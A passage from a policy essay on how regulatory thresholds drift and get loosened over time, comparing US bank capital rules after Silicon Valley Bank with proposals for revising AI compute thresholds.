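The floor slightly raises the requirement for the bank using the first model, which gives 28, and greatly raises it for the bank using the second, which gives only 16. Because the floor is calculated from the standard weights, cutting those weights lowers it. If regulators cut their average from 50% to 45%, the floor falls to about 26 and no longer affects the first bank.

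Congress had already adopted a stricter floor, the Collins Amendment, in 2010. Under it, a large American bank may not use its own models to go below the capital requirement that generally applies to other banks. The agencies also may not set that general requirement quantitatively lower than it was in July 2010. Most of the increases came after that date, so the agencies can reverse them without going below the 2010 level.

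### The size threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

The 2010 law that contained the Collins Amendment applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. For example, these banks had to hold more cash and easily sold assets and undergo stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve (the Fed) estimates their losses in an imagined recession. In May 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. The Fed kept the power to apply rules to banks with more than $100 billion, and in 2019 it adopted a lighter set for them. The 8% minimum capital ratio did not change in either year.

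There was a reasonable case for a higher threshold, since many banks just above $50 billion did ordinary regional lending. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the 2010 law is named after, had called the threshold too low. He was also a director of Signature Bank, which stood to benefit from a higher one and failed in March 2023.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed the same week. Its assets had tripled from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, still below the new threshold. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, its unrealised losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, close to its equity of $16 billion. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee, depositors withdrew $40 billion in one day and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion.

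In April 2023, the Fed published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) failure, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first but also criticised the Fed. Barr's cover letter, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, concluded that a shift in policy had "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards". The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review add that the rules gave SVB a long transition to higher standards once it had grown large enough to face them. Supervisors also did not want to seem to apply big-bank standards early. The review estimated that, under the pre-2019 rules, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022.

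Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who had voted for the 2019 rules, complained that other board members had not reviewed Barr's report before he published it (AFP, *Senior Fed official calls for 'impartial' review into bank failures*, 2023). After Bowman took over Barr's post, the Fed hired a consulting firm, Starling, to examine the failure again. According to the preliminary findings, which Bowman presented in September 2026, supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, but thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong (Once, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*, 2026). Bowman said that the 2018 law had not caused the delays.

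Neither review came from a neutral party. Barr favoured stricter rules, and members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) objected that Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who had designed the 2019 loosening. Barr's review is public, but the Fed has not released Starling's full report. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, described the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

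The two accounts also explain different things. Even if Starling is right about why supervisors were slow, SVB faced weaker liquidity and capital rules than it would have before 2019. How much the old rules would have helped is uncertain. They would have counted against its capital the roughly $2 billion of losses on bonds it might sell, but not the $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep. A bank that meets a liquidity rule can also fail if most of its depositors withdraw their money within two days. The old rules would probably have exposed the problem sooner and given supervisors and managers more time to act, though they might not have used it.

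The 2026 proposals address part of the criticism. Banks with roughly $100 billion to $700 billion in assets would have to count most unrealised gains and losses on bonds they might sell in their capital, with a five-year transition. Barr supports this change.

The Fed also plans to keep its dollar thresholds from becoming outdated. In June 2026, Bautzer's *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* reported that banks wanted the Fed to link the thresholds for harsher rules to economic growth. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that by December the Fed was preparing to adjust thresholds in its own regulations every five years, and that some had not changed in four decades.

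The choice of index substantially affects how fast a threshold rises. If prices rise 2.5% a year, a $100 billion threshold indexed to inflation becomes about $113 billion after five years. If it is instead indexed to an economy that grows 5% a year in nominal terms, it becomes about $128 billion. Inflation indexing keeps the threshold constant in real terms, while growth indexing lets banks become larger in real terms before the stricter rules apply, on the theory that a bank's share of the economy is what matters.

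### Loosening that regulators plan in advance

Under Basel III, regulators are supposed to loosen one requirement, the countercyclical buffer, in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The buffer is normally between 0% and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, and regulators raise it when lending grows quickly. For the bank with risk-weighted assets of 500, a 2% buffer adds 10 to the requirement, and cutting the buffer to zero releases that 10.

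Banks normally get up to a year's notice of an increase in capital requirements because they need time to raise the capital. A cut takes effect at once because a comment period would delay relief during a recession. The reverse timing makes sense for export controls.

The Bank of England cut the buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and cancelled an increase to 2% that it had already announced. It restored the buffer to 1% in December 2022 and raised it to 2% in July 2023, more than three years after the cut. It did so partly because the cut was widely understood as temporary.

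The Fed had never raised its own countercyclical buffer above zero, so it had nothing to release. In April 2020 it loosened the leverage ratio instead, by letting large banks leave US government bonds and deposits at the Fed out of their total assets. It estimated that the change lowered required capital by about 2% overall. The exemption was to expire on 31 March 2021. Banks lobbied for an extension, but on 19 March the Fed announced that the exemption would end on schedule.

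Because the relief had an end date, the old rule would return unless supporters of the relief persuaded the Fed to extend it, and the Fed let it return. But an end date doesn't prevent later changes, and in November 2025 the US agencies loosened the leverage ratio for the largest banks again, by a different method and with no end date.

Until then, the eight largest American banking groups had needed a leverage ratio of 5%, made up of the 3% minimum and a fixed 2% buffer. The new rule replaced the fixed buffer with half of each group's surcharge under the international method. A group with a surcharge of 2% would thus have a buffer of 1% and need capital equal to 4% of its assets instead of 5%. The agencies argued that the ratio had stopped being a backstop and had begun to discourage banks from trading government bonds. In a dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr called the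 change a weakening "without a clear offsetting benefit".

### The American plan, from a 19% increase to a cut

The United States has still not put the 2017 part of Basel III into effect. In July 2023, under Barr, the agencies proposed rules that would have raised requirements for the biggest banks by 19%. Banks campaigned against the plan, and in September 2024 Barr outlined a version that would raise them by 9%, as Banking Dive recounts. The agencies issued a new plan under Bowman on 19 March 2026. Its three parts cover the largest banks' risk weights, other banks' risk weights, and the surcharge for the largest groups.

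| Plan or part of a plan | Change in required core capital for the largest banks |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | +19% |
| September 2024 | +9% |
| March 2026, Basel part alone | +1.4% |
| March 2026, surcharge part alone | −3.8% |
| March 2026, all parts plus stress-test changes | −4.8% |

If the separate figures for the 2026 Basel and surcharge parts in Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* are simply added, the two parts cut capital requirements by about 2.4%, so the stress-test changes must account for a similar amount. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that requirements would fall by 5.2% for midsize banks and 7.8% for smaller banks. Both groups include banks that never used their own models.

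According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the agencies expected total capital to "modestly decrease" but remain substantially higher than before the financial crisis. Miran (2026) argued in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Stephen I. Miran* that banks can pass the burden of excessive requirements on to the public by lending less. Both points are fair, but the comparison with pre-crisis levels does little to justify the size of the cut, because it would have supported a cut twice as large equally well.

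Barr cast the Fed's only vote against the plan. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) counted more than 20 material departures from Basel III that lower requirements. He wrote that each could perhaps be justified on its own, but that together they made the framework significantly weaker.

One dispute concerns how the surcharge treats short-term funding from financial markets, which can disappear in a panic. The Fed meant this factor to contribute 20% of the largest banks' scores, but it contributed about 30% because the banks relied on such funding more than the Fed had expected. The 2026 plan would adjust the formula to bring the share back to 20%. Barr argues instead that the danger was larger than the Fed had thought and that the surcharge should reflect that. Barr has the better argument, since the factor was meant to make risky funding expensive,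 and the proposed formula would lower the surcharge for it after banks had come to use more.

The Fed would also adjust the surcharge formula for past economic growth and then update it automatically. This would partly correct the drift in scores, which gradually rise even for a bank that grows only as fast as the economy. Other changes would make the surcharge harder to manipulate. Banks would report yearly averages for some measures instead of year-end figures, which they can improve for just a few days. The surcharge would move in steps of 0.1 percentage points rather than 0.5, giving banks less reason to stay just under a threshold.

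The plan does end the use of banks' own models for loans, which removes the problem that the German and American studies found. Banks could still use models for trading risk, where the plan drops the output floor and makes the standard calculation a cap. A model could therefore lower a bank's capital requirement below the standard figure but never raise it above that figure. Suppose a bank only trades, and the standard method requires 100 of capital while its model gives 60. Basel III would require 72.5, but the American plan would require 60. If the model gave 120, the American plan would require only 100.

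The order of the changes also matters. Supporters of the November 2025 leverage rule argued that it would have little effect because the risk-weighted requirements were strong. Four months later, the agencies proposed to weaken those requirements. Barr calculated that the earlier rule added 0.6 percentage points to the resulting cut for the largest groups and 2.3 points to the cut for their main banking subsidiaries. With the leverage change included, the eight largest groups' requirements would fall by 6%, or $60 billion.

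This fits the pattern of incremental erosion better than most of the AI cases do, because an official put a number on the combined effect and voted against it. Barr (2026) added in June, in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, that American requirements were already near the low end of the range that researchers consider best for the economy. The rating agency Fitch, which had no vote, also warned that gradual easing could cumulatively erode banks' buffers, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. But the agencies have been open about the loss of protection. They published their estimates, took comments for three months, and included the stress-test changes in their headline figures.

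The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed the end of the 2023 plan, but Kress (2026), in *Courting Crisis*, argued that its replacement would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

The Fed has already finished the stress-test reforms. In September it voted 6–1 to seek public comment on its models and scenarios every year and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). If a test implies a buffer of 3% one year and 5% the next, the bank will need 4%. Averaging makes requirements steadier but delays part of an increase when a bank has become riskier. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that the Fed should vote on the final capital rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

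### Whether the international agreement slowed the loosening

The Basel agreement seems to have limited US cuts to capital requirements where it applied. The part of the 2026 plan that implements Basel III still raises requirements slightly, despite the departures from the agreement that Barr counted. The cuts come mainly from the surcharge and the stress tests, where American rules had been stricter than the agreement required. The US surcharge is the higher of the results from two methods, the international one and the Fed's own, and the Fed proposes to loosen its own.

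An agreed standard also makes loosening easier to see. Barr could count departures from Basel III because every member country's rules can be compared with the same text. But the Basel Committee can't punish a country for departing from the standard. In 2014 it graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", partly because the EU exempted many derivative contracts with ordinary companies from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption, and in 2026 the United States proposed to exempt contracts with clients from the same charge.

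Delays have spread between countries in a similar way. The EU began applying most of the 2017 standards in January 2025, with an output floor that starts at 50% and reaches 72.5% in 2030. It has postponed the new trading rules twice, to January 2027, because its banks would otherwise have had to meet them before their American competitors. The Bank of England postponed its start date from 2026 to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans, and gave banks another year before the new rules for trading models apply. In December 2025 it also lowered its estimate of the capital that the British banking system needs, from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%.

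These postponements were minor compared with refusing to adopt the standards, and without an agreement the EU and Britain might not have adopted an output floor at all. However, because members of the agreement watch one another, the largest member's decisions also spread to the others. EU law lets the Commission delay or soften the trading rules by delegated act if other major countries apply theirs differently. If the Fed adopts a cap on trading requirements where Basel III has a floor, European banks will have a strong case for asking the Commission to use that power.

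## Revision procedures compared

Barr objected to the American bank capital plan because more than 20 changes, each perhaps defensible alone, together made the rules much weaker. Any threshold that officials or companies revise repeatedly can weaken this way, and some revision procedures prevent this better than others.

### Why small loosenings add up

Small revisions can add up to a large change without triggering a limit on individual revisions. Ten successive cuts of 10% to the number of models that need testing would leave about 35% of the original number (0.9^10). If the law required special approval only for a single cut above 20%, none of these cuts would need it. If the 20% limit applied to the total reduction since the start, the third cut would need approval because it would bring the total to 27%. The US government raised its supercomputer limit almost a thousandfold in seven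 revisions, but the average revision less than tripled it.

The people who bear the cost of a rule are also better organised than the people it protects. Suppose an exemption would save 20 developers $3 million each a year, but raise the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident by 0.2 percentage points. The expected harm is $100 million a year, well above the $60 million saved. Spread over 330 million people, though, the harm is about 30 cents each. Hardly anyone will write a letter over that amount, while each developer would save enough to make hiring a lobbyist worthwhile.

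The exemption will probably look harmless afterwards, too, because there is a 98% chance that ten years will pass without the additional accident. Officials may then treat those ten years as evidence for another exemption. Ten such exemptions would add two percentage points to the yearly risk, which means about an 18% chance of an additional accident over ten years.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. When it did and the shuttle still returned safely, they analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, and later they accepted worse damage. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan concluded that most of the people involved had followed the rules, and that each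 decision had seemed reasonable in light of the one before. AI regulators may have less warning than NASA did, because engineers could inspect the seals after a flight, while an untested model could come close to causing harm without anyone noticing.

Drift adds to these losses. In 2004, the political scientist Jacob Hacker described "policy drift" in American social programmes, which protected people less as jobs and families changed. Drift in a compute threshold also creates uneven political pressure. Companies that newly cross the threshold know it and ask for relief, but the public doesn't find out about a dangerous model that stays below it.

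### Ten design choices

The table compares ten parts of a revision procedure, using the case that tests each one best.

| Design choice | Intended effect | Best test | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes and who decides | Someone with no stake in a change can refuse it | Anthropic's July 2026 change to its AI-research threshold | The company proposed and approved the change itself |
| Evidence required | Whoever wants a change must justify it | US supercomputer limits | The limits rose despite incomplete reports |
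| Review dates | Officials re-examine the value on schedule | US air quality standards | EPA missed its dates, and sometimes nobody sued |
| Default after a missed deadline | Nobody gains from delay | The 2024 fine-particle limit | States owe no new clean-up plans until EPA names the polluted areas |
| Notice and waiting period | Critics can respond before a change takes effect | The 60-day wait for supercomputer limits | GAO could not finish its reviews in time |
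| Outside review | Independent experts check the reasoning | EPA's science advisers | New administrations replaced the advisers |
| Harder path for loosening | Protection survives a change of government | The ban on weaker US appliance standards | Officials redefined showerheads and dishwashers |
| Backstop measure | A second requirement limits the damage if the main one weakens | The leverage ratio for banks | US regulators loosened it shortly before proposing to loosen the main requirement |
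| Automatic indexing | The value changes without a new decision | The cap on H200 exports to China | The cap rises with American sales, whatever the danger |
| Expiry date | Relief ends unless officials renew it | The Fed's 2020 leverage relief, which ended on time | Regulators loosened the ratio again later, with no end date |

A duty to present evidence achieves little unless someone can reject the evidence. Presidents had to report to Congress before raising the supercomputer limits, but Congress could stop an increase only by passing a law. EPA faces a stronger check, because a court can strike down an air quality standard that the agency has not reasonably explained. A company's board could provide a similar check if it had to approve each change to a threshold and included people with no financial interest in the result.

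Setting clear review intervals seems to lead to more reviews. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey in which US federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a clear interval, such as "at least every X years". All the agencies reported that reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time, but they were judging their own work, so this is only modest evidence that the reviews helped.

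What happens to a threshold when a review is missed determines who benefits from the delay. If the old compute threshold stays in force while better algorithms weaken it, delay helps anyone who wants a weaker rule. A law could instead cut the threshold to a third of its value whenever the regulator misses a review deadline. Developers would then want a prompt and competent review. However, officials who favour strict rules might skip the review on purpose, so the law would also need to let developers go to court to force one.

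The right waiting period depends on how long an outside check takes. GAO's review of the 2002 supercomputer increase took a little over seven months from the president's report, so an eight-month wait would have been long enough for it. For export controls, the wait should apply only to loosening, because a wait before tightening would let buyers stock up.

Outside reviewers need protection from the people whose decisions they review. Staggered fixed terms would help, because a new administration could then replace only some of the EPA's advisers at once. A company that pays for a review of its own threshold could let an independent body choose the reviewer.

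A ban on weaker standards has to cover definitions and tests as well as the numerical limit, or officials can get around it as they did with showerheads. An AI law could ban any change that reduces the number of models covered or weakens their safeguards.

Backstops work best when regulators can't weaken both measures in quick succession. A law could have required the American bank regulators to publish the combined effect of any two such changes made within, say, two years. A compute limit could serve as the backstop for a capability threshold, and companies would have to maintain basic security above that limit regardless of their test results.

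Expiry dates suit exemptions better than protections, because opponents of a protection can let it lapse just by preventing a vote to renew it.

### Programmes that plan to learn

Some regulators combine several of these features so that they can revise a rule as the evidence changes. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 American initiatives and found only five that committed in advance to re-examining a rule and gathered new evidence for that purpose. The five covered air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

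Six of the rejected cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some programmes changed rules without studying their effects, while others produced studies that led to no changes. The federal road safety agency, for example, published evaluations of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

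All five successful programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The board was part of the transport department until 1975. Congress made it independent after cargo doors failed on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. The board cannot enforce its recommendations, but authorities later carried out more than 80% of them.

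A planned review also gives researchers a reason to study an existing rule. If everyone expects the rule to be permanent, funders prefer to pay for research on decisions that are still open. Before EPA's particle reviews, Congress paid for a ten-year research programme on the main uncertainties. AI regulators would need much faster studies than the biology trial that Anthropic supported, which newer models made outdated.

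McCray and colleagues suggest that agencies resist this approach because companies may object to complying with a rule that might soon change, officials don't want to look inconsistent, and small budgets leave little money for old rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Evidence-First Regulation* adds that agencies concentrate their analysis before adoption because others can most easily check that work when a rule comes out. The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021) calls the results of past reviews "episodic and limited" and suggests making reviews periodic.

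Regular reviews won't help if the reviewer has the wrong task. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, attribute part of the slow progress in retrospective analysis to a mismatch between a review's goals and the institution that carries it out. They distinguish between checking whether a rule is still relevant, improving it, and learning lessons for other rules. California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to check each year whether the definition of a frontier model is still relevant. That would amount to planned adaptation only if someone also tested models on both sides of 10^26 FLOP and the legislature acted on the results.

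### Proposals for AI thresholds

LawAI told California's working group in 2025 that updating is "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". It identified three obstacles: companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law beyond what they intended, and the agency may not know enough to choose a good value.

LawAI recommends reviewing thresholds at predictable intervals, with a set procedure and public comment. It also recommends naming a capable body to update them, giving that body the data, staff and outside experts it needs, and allowing it to act between reviews when necessary.

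A purpose clause addresses the fear of overreach by stating what future updates may cover. LawAI's first example limits updates to models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk. The second criterion matters most for safety because it lets a regulator cover a dangerous model that is no longer among the most advanced. Another example requires the regulator to exclude models it "confidently believes pose little or no material risk". A regulator who is unsure must therefore keep a model covered, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to loosen the rules.

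LawAI also suggests exempting individual models, for instance those that have been in use for months without contributing to a particular risk. The regulator could then relieve harmless models without raising the threshold for all of them. The exemption should be temporary, since users may later find ways to make the model more capable.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes that Congress let an agency put an update into force before taking comments. This would help the agency respond to a new danger, but it would be a poor way to loosen a threshold, because developers could release models under the weaker rule before anyone had examined the reasons for it.

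Regulators could also tie the threshold to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning compare three versions of this rule, and the choice largely determines the regulator's workload. Covering models within a factor of about 3.2 of the largest run would add a median of 6 to 8 new models a year through 2028. A factor of ten would add 14 to 16, and a factor of about 32 would add 20 to 24. But if one company carried out a training run ten times as large as any before, the threshold would rise tenfold, and its rivals' next models could escape the rule without being any safer.

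A threshold could instead depend on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, offer sample wording for a law that covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models and legislators can follow company spending more easily than training methods. It also avoids some questions about how to count compute, such as whether the operations used to serve customers count as training when a model keeps learning after release.

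Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a capability threshold gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since a company that finds one takes on new duties. A spending threshold removes this incentive.

The $1 billion figure would still need regular review. Epoch AI estimated that spending on hardware for the largest training runs grew about threefold a year. A company whose AI spending grew that fast would go from $40 million in 2025 to more than $1 billion in 2028. Few companies will increase their spending as fast as the leaders, but the number above a fixed dollar figure could still rise quickly.

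Companies might also split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and that there are so few leading developers that such a split would be obvious. They say less about dangerous models from small companies. They expect company-based rules to remain necessary if such models become common, but perhaps not to be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer.

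OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits that companies could raise only after making progress on safety. As Kaplan describes the idea, each laboratory would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Progress on safety is a better reason to loosen a limit than industry growth. However, if each laboratory judges its own progress, a company under commercial pressure can decide that it has reached the milestone.

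### One threshold under four rules

Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023 because it worries about what models of that size can do. It could then keep the number fixed, index it every year to the largest training run, lower it as algorithms improve, or leave it to a panel of experts. The example uses these assumptions:

- The largest run takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, as Gemini Ultra did, and grows fivefold a year, the rate that Epoch AI gives for leading language models.
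- The compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year for models of every size.
- The indexed threshold is always a fifth of the largest run, so it also starts at 10^25 FLOP.
- The panel reviews the threshold in 2025 and 2027. In 2025 it finds the dangerous ability in models down to 3 × 10^24 FLOP and lowers the threshold to that figure. It misses the 2027 review, so by default the threshold falls to a third, or 10^24 FLOP.

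The last four columns show whether each rule would cover a new model in 2028.

| Rule | Threshold in 2026 (FLOP) | Threshold in 2028 (FLOP) | Leading laboratory, 10^29 | Smaller rival, 10^27 | Start-up, 5 × 10^24 | University, 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Indexed to the largest run | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^28 | Yes | No | No | No |
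| Lowered with efficiency | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert panel with a default | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If training efficiency triples every year for five years, it rises 243-fold (3^5). The start-up's model is therefore as capable as one that would have taken 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to train in 2023, about 24 times Gemini Ultra's compute. The fixed rule does not cover it, although Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by 2028.

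The indexed rule would be the easiest to administer, covering perhaps ten new models a year. However, it would miss the smaller rival, whose model matches one that would have taken 2.4 × 10^29 FLOP to train in 2023. This result doesn't depend much on the assumed growth rate. Growth between 2023 and 2025 appears to have been closer to threefold a year, based on the largest run Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At that rate, the indexed threshold would be about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2028, still above the compute used to train the rival's model.

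*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites Anthropic's December disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier of capability, took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning. That is also a fifth of Grok 4's compute, so a rule that covered only models above that amount would miss some of the most capable models in the world. The same Claude models would not exceed the main compute threshold in California's SB 53.

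Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves would cover all four models. The university's model should be covered if the assumptions hold, because it matches one that took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023. But the rule would also cover hundreds of other small models, and the regulator would have to know the rate of progress far more precisely than anyone does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the estimate that the compute requirement halves about every eight months. Over five years, the two ends of that interval give thresholds of about 10^21 and 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which differ by a factor of more than 500.

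Other estimates go much higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the threshold in 2028 would be about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a single A100 chip could perform in 41 seconds at full speed. A legislature couldn't sensibly write such a formula into law without a lower bound.

A single rate may not suit models of every size, either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests, based on extrapolation, that most gains from 2017 to 2023 came from two innovations that help large models more than small ones. If so, the university's model may be less capable than the example assumes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared actual models trained with similar compute and found yearly gains of 0.1 to 1.6 points on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

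The panel does fairly well here because its tests found the danger and the default tightened the rule. If developers had persuaded the panel to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in 2025, the default would have lowered it only to 3.3 × 10^25 by 2028, and the start-up's model would not have been covered. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that a power to revise thresholds quickly doesn't settle how experts should choose the new number, and suggests using capability evaluations to calibrate the compute threshold. For instance, the panel could test a sample of models just below its threshold every year and lower the threshold if any showed the dangerous ability.

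### The case against making change hard

Early AI thresholds were partly guesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models above 10^26 FLOP to be particularly likely to cause a catastrophe, and supporters of that figure mostly defended it as a rough proxy for the next generation of models. A legislature that makes such a number very hard to raise may burden harmless models for years and make the next legislature more cautious about setting a strict threshold.

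A rule that can't be adjusted may be dropped, as Anthropic's general duty to pause was in 2026. Executive Order 14110 allowed officials to change its threshold, but it was still revoked. A rule's legal basis and political support may matter more to its survival than how easily officials can change its threshold.

Companies and the public also benefit from stable rules. *Regulatory Trial and Error* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) cites law professor Aaron Nielson's argument that some "ossification" can be good because people can plan around rules that don't keep changing. This argument supports making thresholds hard to tighten as well as hard to loosen, but slow tightening is dangerous when a new capability can spread within months. If a regulator needed a full scientific review, an eight-month wait and a legislative vote to lower a compute threshold, a dangerous model could be in wide use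 before the new threshold took effect.

Most of these problems call for different procedures for loosening and tightening a threshold. A regulator could tighten one immediately, but the change would lapse after six months unless the regulator justified it. Before loosening one, the regulator would have to publish the evidence and the total change since the original value, obtain an outside review, and complete a waiting period. If the original threshold was a guess, the law could also schedule an early review, perhaps after two years, in which the regulator could raise or lower the number without a presumption in favour of the original value.
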